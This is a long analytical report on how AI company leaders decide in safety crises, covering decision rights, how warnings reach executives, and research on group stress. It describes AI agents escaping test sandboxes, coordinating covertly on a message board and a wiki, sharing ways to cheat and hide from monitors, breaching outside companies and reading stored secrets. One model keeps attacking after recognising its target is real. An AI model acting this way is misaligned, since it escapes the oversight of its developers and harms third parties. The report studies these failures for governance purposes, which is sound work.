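# How AI Company Leaders Decide in a Safety Crisis

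## Who decides in a safety crisis at an AI company, and on what authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A new model's abilities become clear only through testing, and some of them are dangerous. For example, a model that helps a software owner find flaws can also help a thief find them. Occasionally, a test shows that a model could do more harm than the company had prepared for, or a model does real damage before anyone notices. A few executives, advisers and directors (the decision group) then have hours or days to choose whether to stop, delay, disclose or go on. Psychologists, historians and organisational researchers have studied such decisions since the 1960s, mostly in governments, armed forces and hazardous industries. No study has observed AI executives deciding in a crisis under controlled conditions.

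OpenAI faced two safety crises in the summer of 2026. In July its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Within weeks OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company responded by pausing some training, tightening monitoring and promising to rewrite those rules. Before that, people at OpenAI had to decide which work to stop, for how long, and what to tell Hugging Face, governments and the public.

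In 1963, the American political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis by three features: it threatens something the organisation values highly, leaves little time to respond, and takes the organisation by surprise. The gradual loss of jobs to AI may be grave, but it doesn't meet this definition because it leaves years to respond. How grave a threat has to be is partly a matter of choice, and OpenAI alone has two thresholds. Its main safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concern harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A companion document written for regulators in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident.

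Surprise is an awkward criterion for a crisis at an AI company, because these companies have described dangerous abilities in print years ahead of time. Michael Brecher, who studied international crises, dropped surprise from his definition in the 1970s, since leaders who see trouble coming can still face a grave threat and a deadline. A middle position fits AI companies best, in which a safety crisis threatens serious harm, leaves little time to decide and takes a form the company did not expect. OpenAI had long written about models that could attack well-defended systems. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in August that the company had misjudged the one that got out, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

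A safety crisis can begin when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, before the model has hurt anyone. The company then largely sets its own deadline, either a planned release or the start of the next training run, and can usually move it. The disagreement is about what the results mean. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. The verdict also depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, about which people can easily disagree. For example, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, and no single score can establish that a model can do this. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model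 as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

When an incident is already under way, how long the group has to act depends on the model, an intruder or the law. The group doesn't have to argue about whether the danger is real, but it may not know how far the damage has spread or whether it has ended, and outsiders may be waiting for information they need to protect themselves. OpenAI's governance framework outlines a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for these cases. Staff, automated monitors, users, regulators or journalists can raise the alarm. Response teams then judge how severe the incident is, contain it, look for the cause and work out which authorities the company must inform.

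### What the group can choose

The choices differ a good deal in what the company can take back.

| Choice | What it involves | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | End or pause training or a test | Yes, from a saved copy of the model, though the lost time is gone |
| Isolate a model | Cut its network access and cancel the passwords and keys it can use | Yes, but isolation does not undo what the model has already done outside |
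| Restrict internal use | Limit which staff and automated systems may run the model | Yes |
| Delay or limit a release | Hold the model back, or offer it only to vetted users or with some functions off | Yes, as long as the company has not published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) |
| Warn affected parties | Tell companies or people whom the model has harmed or may harm | No |
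| Tell governments | Report to regulators, police or security agencies | No |
| Disclose publicly | Publish what happened or what the test found | No |

OpenAI used several of the reversible options in August. It paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Axios reported that many research jobs involving Astra or hacking stayed frozen until they could meet a stricter security standard.

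By November, OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training jobs also stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If a stop comes late, it is therefore probably because people were slow to notice the problem or to decide what to do about it.

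The choice is harder once customers are using a model. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on incident response for advanced models, covers contingency plans for when pre-release checks fall short. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit what the model does, cut off some users or withdraw it, but customers may already depend on it. A company that has published the weights cannot recall the copies.

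The group has good reason to stop first and argue afterwards, because it can restart a run next week but cannot take back a stolen password or a leaked model. However, a hasty shutdown can wipe traces in a computer's memory that investigators need. A long delay gives more time to competitors, and sometimes to attackers whom the model would have helped defenders stop.

Disclosure, by contrast, cannot be undone, and an early warning may be wrong or may reveal a flaw that attackers can still use. The group is not always free to choose whether to disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Governments may also report incidents to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part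 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

### Who holds the formal power

OpenAI sets out its decision rights in an appendix to its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because, Constantin reported, it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Its *Path to Astra* of 1 September still classified the new model under the existing framework. The 2025 decision rights therefore seem to remain in force.

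Under those rules, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and planned safeguards, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has final say within the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI stated has no power to "filibuster". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted at the time that the company did not name the members when it published the framework.

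OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. It now sits under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions, demand reports and delay a release, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. The appendix doesn't require leadership to get the committee's consent beforehand, so in a fast crisis the directors would probably have to correct a decision after it was made. Even with the formal power to overrule leadership, the board may not be able to enforce its decision. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

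Two clauses in the framework bear directly on emergencies. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask the Safety Advisory Group to fast-track a report, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate reaction. This clause sets no time limit and does not name anyone who may halt work while the group reviews the report. The other clause requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt takes effect only after people inside the company have concluded that the model is Critical, and OpenAI itself writes the standard the safeguards must meet.

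Anthropic has changed its rules more often. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the current version, 3.3, took effect on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The largest change came in February 2026. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, describes how version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic mainly argued that a company which slows down alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because an escape clause in a footnote had always made the promise conditional. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

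Whether Anthropic pauses is therefore a judgement made mainly by management. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under version 2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees compliance, made the final decision on a release together and then informed the board. Version 3.0 kept the officer's position.

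Anthropic's board gets involved under narrow conditions. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. The directors must approve the report if those reasons include marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval for every model above a certain level of capability, which implies that it does not.

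The same special approval requires the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no close parallel at the other two companies. Its trustees, who since July have included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes it as controlling the board. Since April, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has had to brief them regularly. These powers suit problems that unfold over months. The trustees could remove directors who had handled a crisis badly, but none of these powers lets them stop a training run immediately.

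Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so final authority lies with Google's management and, above it, the board of the parent company, Alphabet. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, left suitable governance bodies to approve a response plan once a model reached a warning level. It gave three councils as examples, two within Google DeepMind and one at Google. It did not specify which council would prevail in a disagreement, or who could act before any of them met.

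### How much the published rules pin down

Vagueness of this kind is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The median for governance, which covers decision-making, was 20%. A company that copied the best current practice among its peers on every governance criterion would reach 75%. The gap between these two figures was the widest of the four areas in the study, and it suggests that companies could fix much of the problem by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry.

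Risk ownership was among the weakest areas, with a median score of zero for having an executive with dedicated responsibility for risk. Only Anthropic documented a similar post in detail, scoring 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something close to it. On go/no-go decisions, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. This also weakens escalation, because an employee who needs to pass a warning up quickly has to know who has the authority to act on it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

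Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company's documents contained a commitment, without judging its quality, and they caution that practice may not match what is written. A company with vague public documents may have a precise internal procedure; OpenAI, for instance, publishes only an outline of its incident plan. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to its public text. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken that promise.

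Ownership of risk was also the underlying issue in a public dispute about OpenAI in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

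Both accounts have separate people in charge of separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters in a crisis because the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, gave the Preparedness team the job of combining research, test results and forecasts from across the company into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. The denial establishes a reporting line but doesn't make clear who does that job now. It may be Jain or someone on Jain's staff. If nobody does it, the advisory group has to gather the information itself from several specialists when it has the least time.

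### The kinds of evidence

Formal rights determine who may decide, but not how a group behaves when it has to use them. All the evidence on that behavior has gaps. Experiments come closest to proving cause and effect, because researchers can randomly assign groups to work with or without time pressure, for example, and compare the results. But their subjects are mostly students or paid volunteers who have never met and who lose nothing if they choose badly. Archives record real leaders who had a great deal to lose. President Kennedy secretly recorded the advisers he convened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and historians can follow their arguments almost word for word. Such cases are few, however, and every nuclear standoff on record ended without nuclear war, so the archives contain no failures to compare with the successes.

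Field researchers have spent long periods on aircraft carriers and in other organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Because they mostly chose organisations with good records, it is difficult to tell which of the habits they found prevent accidents and which are also common in unsafe organisations. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations every day, whereas an AI company may face a particular crisis only once.

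Only the companies' own incident reports deal directly with AI, and the companies have lawyers, customers and investors to think of when they write them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a document meant to promote its policy proposals, OpenAI briefly describes the Hugging Face incident. It concedes that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Such reports tend to focus on what the models did and how engineers repaired the damage, and they seldom record who in the company wanted to stop, who wanted to carry on and what changed anyone's mind.

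## How a warning reaches the people who can act

A chief executive can halt a dangerous test only after hearing about it. The first person to notice something odd is often an engineer or on-call staff member with no say over the company's plans, and the warning may pass through several people before it reaches someone who does have a say. It may arrive late or sound harmless by the time it arrives, and sometimes it never reaches them.

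A warning reaches someone who can act on it in five steps. First, a person or an automated monitor detects something unusual. Someone then interprets it by working out what caused it and what it might lead to. Next, someone classifies it, for example as a software fault, a security incident or a safety problem, and the label usually determines who handles it and how quickly. A person who cannot settle the matter then escalates it to someone more senior. Finally, a person with the authority to act receives the warning and understands that it calls for a decision.

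Each step can fail. Detection fails if nobody monitors the place where the trouble starts. Interpretation fails when a harmless explanation fits the facts. This is a particular problem in hacking tests, where a model doing what the test asks already looks like an attacker. Classification fails when a problem belongs to two categories or to none, and each team assumes another is handling it. People fail to escalate because they don't know whom to tell or fear the consequences for themselves. An executive may hear a warning as one technical update among many, or be too busy with another emergency to take it in.

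### Who at OpenAI knew what, and when

The Hugging Face incident, which began during a hacking test, is the best-documented case of an AI company missing warnings. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent (a model working on its own) using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to | That team |
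| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | The on-call responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found a serious breach of an internal service and opened a security incident | The responders and their leaders, who did not know the significance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The same people, presumably |
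| 11–13 July | Models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Staff knew of the attack but not who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Security responders |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests | Security responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own investigation with the attack and told Hugging Face | The investigators, and leadership soon after |
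| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | Everyone |

About 54 days passed between the first sighting and the 19 July alert that set off the full response. The last 22 of those days came after on-call staff had looked into the June alert, and the last 14 came after OpenAI had opened a security incident. Responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the July alert. Nearly all of the delay came before that alert, while several groups of employees each knew part of what was happening.

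An AI intruder can do a lot in five and a half hours. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Shutting down all work involving that family of models also took much longer than stopping the test. Staff reported on 23 July that they had done so, then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

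OpenAI did not notice the breach at Hugging Face for about a week. Its monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers who were running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too generous, because the company improved the monitor after the incident using what it had learned about that behaviour, and it gave no false-alarm rate.

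Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July did not help much at first. It blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, and OpenAI had found agents misbehaving in its own systems less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data. The two companies made the connection three days later, partly by luck. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face replied that it already had, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI.

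Almost everything known about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July. That excludes the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the response on 19 July. OpenAI's timeline also omits when Altman or the Safety and Security Committee first heard of the problem, so the last step, when a warning reaches someone with authority, is the hardest to check.

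### Why the July responders did not know

On 5 July, responders investigated a crashed service and found signs of a break-in. They took the service offline, preserved its data, closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt it. This was sound work for the problem as they understood it. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents implied, so they could reasonably conclude that the repairs had dealt with the danger. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC.

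The team that saw the message board in May would have had a different view. Even after engineers fix a security flaw, a model that has learned to look for ways out will keep looking for others. If it can also leave notes for other agents, each of them can start where the last one stopped. Someone who knew that the model was looking for ways out and that agents could share notes would have had grounds to keep the tests off until the company understood the behaviour. That person might still have restarted the tests, because they were part of preparing new models and a longer pause would have delayed that work.

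The responders who looked into the alert of 27 June identified the message board, as the team in May had. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident did not know about it. Whatever the on-call staff wrote down either didn't reach those leaders or didn't strike them as important. A handover within the response teams would have been enough to inform them, even if the security staff in July never heard from the team in May.

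The difficulty of classifying the behaviour probably contributed. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several specialist teams. A researcher who studies model behaviour would see an agent leaving notes for another agent as a curiosity, a security engineer would see a breached service as a set of flaws to close, and nobody had the job of connecting the two.

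It is also unclear who could have stopped the test in June. According to the technical report, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they determined this. If the staff only advised, someone else was responsible for the decision, and OpenAI has not identified that person. OpenAI has also not said who approved the restart on 7 July. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that the old rules did not settle these questions.

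### How anomalies come to seem normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, when engineers had known for years about damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated anomalies. The design allowed for no damage to the seals, but when damage appeared on an early flight, engineers investigated, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle kept coming home safely, and they compared each new case with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. On the unusually cold morning of the *Challenger* launch, the seals failed and all seven people on board died.

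Disturbingly, nobody in Vaughan's account had to break a rule. Managers held the required reviews and signed the required forms. The warnings were mixed, since flights with damage alternated with flights without it, and they had become routine. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the ordinary division of work keeps people from seeing what others know, even when nobody means to hide it.

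Normalisation could explain the advice of 27 June, but structural secrecy better explains what happened in July. Models had long looked for shortcuts in their tests, and OpenAI describes combating this as a constant effort. Most of the shortcuts were simple, such as finding an answer on a public website, so staff used to them might have seen a group of agents cheating more elaborately as more of the same. But OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, and the rest of the record fits normalisation less well. NASA's engineers accepted the damage over several years and many flights, whereas the Hugging Face warnings came within about six weeks and reached different people. On 5 July the responders treated the breach as serious and took the service offline. Structural secrecy calls for a different remedy, because reminding staff to take anomalies seriously would not have told the responders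 what their colleagues had seen.

### Labels, attention and fear

Researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki over about two months, exchanging tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the company did eventually detect and contain the agents, but the public didn't find out until Reuters published the story in September.

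OpenAI then described the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. The label matters because a security breach has a victim and often a legal deadline for reporting it, while US law did not require companies to report misalignment. European law may be stricter. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

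Executives may also have had little attention to spare. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, which relays Reuters' reporting, officials at OpenAI had known of the matter for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the claim about executives. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

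A reporting process works only if people are willing to use it. About two weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company says it found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and does not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The three wrote in an open letter that current employees were now "afraid to speak."

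OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Which account is right may matter less for escalation, because an employee deciding whether to send a worrying message to another team or an outside reviewer doesn't know the details either and has to guess what the company will tolerate. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI staff are now raising fewer concerns.

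### How Anthropic and Meta found their own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July served as a warning to its competitors. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. That same day it found cases in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it immediately stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, and the affected organisations, except for one that it had still not managed to reach when it published its findings on 30 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

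Anthropic was slow to detect the problem but quick to act on it. The earliest incidents dated from April, and no one noticed them for roughly three months, including the two victims Anthropic reached. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines had internet access, and both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Yet on 23 July Anthropic stopped its tests on suspicion alone, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue after confirming that agents were misusing an internal service. This comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because by the time its staff had to decide, they had learned from another company's disaster exactly what to look for and what harm waiting might do.

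Anthropic also chose its own label for the incidents. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had told Claude that there was no internet access and that the targets were part of an exercise. But one of the three models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Classifying all the incidents as configuration errors could send the warning to the people who manage test environments but not to those who study how models behave. Anthropic did not treat the incidents only as configuration errors, since it promised more training on the behaviour as well as tighter controls.

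Much less is known about Meta. On 5 August, after a report in The Information, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service during a test that Irregular ran. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Anthropic had told Irregular about the problem nine days before Meta confirmed the incident. The public record does not show when Irregular warned Meta, or whether Meta had already found the incident itself.

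*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a spokesperson promised a full retrospective once Meta had all the facts. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped account of when it detected the activity, contacted Irregular and notified the affected organisations. Until such a timeline is public, nobody outside Meta can judge whether its escalation worked.

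Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how slow detection had been and by the lack of real-time monitoring. In the two cases with a published timeline, the push to make the connection or to search came largely from another company, Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and OpenAI in Anthropic's. A warning can also start outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

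### How many alerts were harmless?

Readers of OpenAI's timeline know how it ended, which makes the early signs look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than the other readers did. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge its staff. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

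A fair judgement would require knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing. OpenAI does not appear to have published that number, and its timeline naturally leaves those alerts out. Anthropic's review gives some idea of how rare the serious cases are. Of the 141,006 test runs it examined, six involved a break-in at a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a monitor caught all six but also raised a false alarm in one of every thousand harmless runs. It would produce about 147 alarms, about 141 of them false. A responder who dismissed every alarm would be right about 96% of the time.

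False alarms also change how people behave. In a 2013 review of research on hospital alarms, the nurses Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported that 72% to 99% of alarms were false, and that staff who hear too many alarms become desensitised to them. Executives have even less time for false alarms than nurses do. If all 147 went to the head of safety and each took 20 minutes, they would take 49 hours. If everyone had to escalate everything, the people at the top would soon stop reading the warnings.

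However, stopping a test is much less disruptive than occupying an executive. Let *C* be the harm from stopping unnecessarily, *L* the harm from letting a real breach continue, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. Stopping is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a breach does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, stopping makes sense when *p* is above about 1%. For the imaginary monitor, 4% of alarms are real, which is well above that threshold. It would therefore be reasonable to let junior staff pause the affected run on weak evidence and to tell executives only about the cases that survive a closer look.

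Responders had already investigated the alert of 27 June and found agents doing something that nobody had authorised, so it was not a false alarm in the ordinary sense. It should be compared with other confirmed cases of agents crossing a boundary, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those ended harmlessly. If hundreds did, the advice to carry on is easier to defend.

Even then, the three warnings together were stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose that one test in 1,000 is heading for a serious breach, and that each warning is five times as likely in such a test as in a harmless one. A single warning raises the probability to about 0.5%, which is below the 1% bar, so someone who saw only that warning could sensibly let the test continue. Three independent warnings raise it to about 11%. The real warnings partly reflected the same behaviour, so they were not independent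 and the true figure would be lower. But someone needed all three to make even a rough estimate of this kind, and the leaders who handled the incident in July apparently had only one.

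## What threat and time pressure do to a small group

Even when every warning reaches the decision group, pressure can interfere with how its members absorb the warnings, share what they know and choose. The best-known account of this is the threat-rigidity thesis, which *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) applies to individuals, groups and whole organisations.

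The process begins when people perceive a threat, which the thesis defines, in Amabile and Conti's (1999) summary, as impending harm to their vital interests. The group's attention narrows, and it draws on fewer sources of information. Control also tightens, so that fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both changes push the group towards the response it has learned best. Because the definition depends on what people perceive, a competitor's product launch could set off the process as readily as a dangerous model.

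Rigidity can help when the problem is familiar. If an intruder has stolen a password, a security team that ignores everything else, takes orders from one person and follows its usual routine will probably do better than a team that stops to debate. When the problem is new, the same habits lead people to solve the wrong problem quickly. A group under threat also takes in less information, which makes it harder to tell which kind of problem it faces.

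Staw and colleagues built the thesis from earlier research and collected no new data. Much of the evidence since then also comes from individuals. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, describes an experiment in which people who expected electric shocks considered fewer of the possible answers to a test, looked at them less systematically and chose worse. But it also cites an experiment in which people who searched hastily did better than careful ones, whose performance fell under time pressure. A narrow search may not be a mistake when a thorough one would take too long. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the thesis, still lists which kinds of threat produce rigidity as a question for future work.

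### Experiments on groups

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly published an early direct test of the thesis in 1985. They studied 24 groups of management students who ran companies in a business simulation lasting several days, and compared how the groups made decisions under high and low threat. Under high threat the groups used less information, as the thesis predicts, but control did not become more concentrated. The students risked only losing a game, but they had worked together for days, which makes them more like an executive team than the strangers in most experiments are.

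Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, looked more closely at control. They asked 78 students at a US Navy technical school to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each student chose, saw a partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The partner was an actor on videotape, introduced as either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. The researchers arranged for the two to disagree on most of the 25 trials. They also warned some students to expect tear gas in the room, though none was released, and told them that the team's score would depend on them alone.

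Students paired with the lieutenant kept their own answer in 57% of disagreements under normal conditions and 41% under stress. For the higher-ranking students, who were paired with the seaman, the figure fell from 73% to about 60%. Stress made both groups give way more often, and by similar amounts. If stress made leaders more domineering, the higher-ranking students should have given way less often.

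This is only somewhat encouraging for anyone who has to warn a chief executive. The patterns had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether listening more improved the decisions. The partner's opinion also appeared automatically, whereas in a meeting somebody has to speak up. Driskell and Salas cite a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a landing. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take over. Under stress, subordinates may become less willing to object even when their leader is willing to listen.

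Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) found what seems to be the opposite effect in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*. They put 100 naval personnel in groups of three and gave them a simulated radar screen showing their own ship surrounded by many unidentified contacts, according to The Independent's *Stress at work makes staff more selfish, says study*. Under high stress, people thought less about the team and more about their own part of the task, and the teams performed worse. When the researchers controlled for this loss of team perspective, stress had a much weaker effect on performance. That suggests the loss explains much of the damage, but the researchers measured team perspective rather than assigning it at random, so something else could have lowered both team perspective and performance.

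The two studies may conflict because their tasks differed. In the 1991 study, the partner's answer was already on the screen and took little effort to consider. In the 1999 study, people had their own work to do, and attending to colleagues took time away from it. If this is right, stressed people accept advice put in front of them but do less to seek it out or offer it. An executive would then need someone whose job is to collect what the others know. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

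### Time and options in 1914 and 1962

The political scientist Ole Holsti looked for similar effects among leaders with far more at stake. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) uses the diplomatic record of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia between 27 June and 4 August 1914, as the First World War approached. Researchers coded the documents for references to time pressure and for whether the writer saw a choice of actions. Holsti divided the record into 12 periods with roughly equal amounts of text and tested whether references to time pressure were more frequent after 28 July than before. Agreement between coders was high, at 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

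As the crisis deepened, leaders wrote more about time and concentrated on immediate consequences. They saw few and shrinking options for themselves and their allies, but believed that their enemies were still free to choose. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) quotes a later summary in which Holsti says this made them feel less responsible for what might follow. Kaiser Wilhelm II, for instance, told the tsar that the tsar could still avert disaster. Holsti found much the same pattern in documents meant only for colleagues, which suggests that leaders were not writing such things merely to shift the blame.

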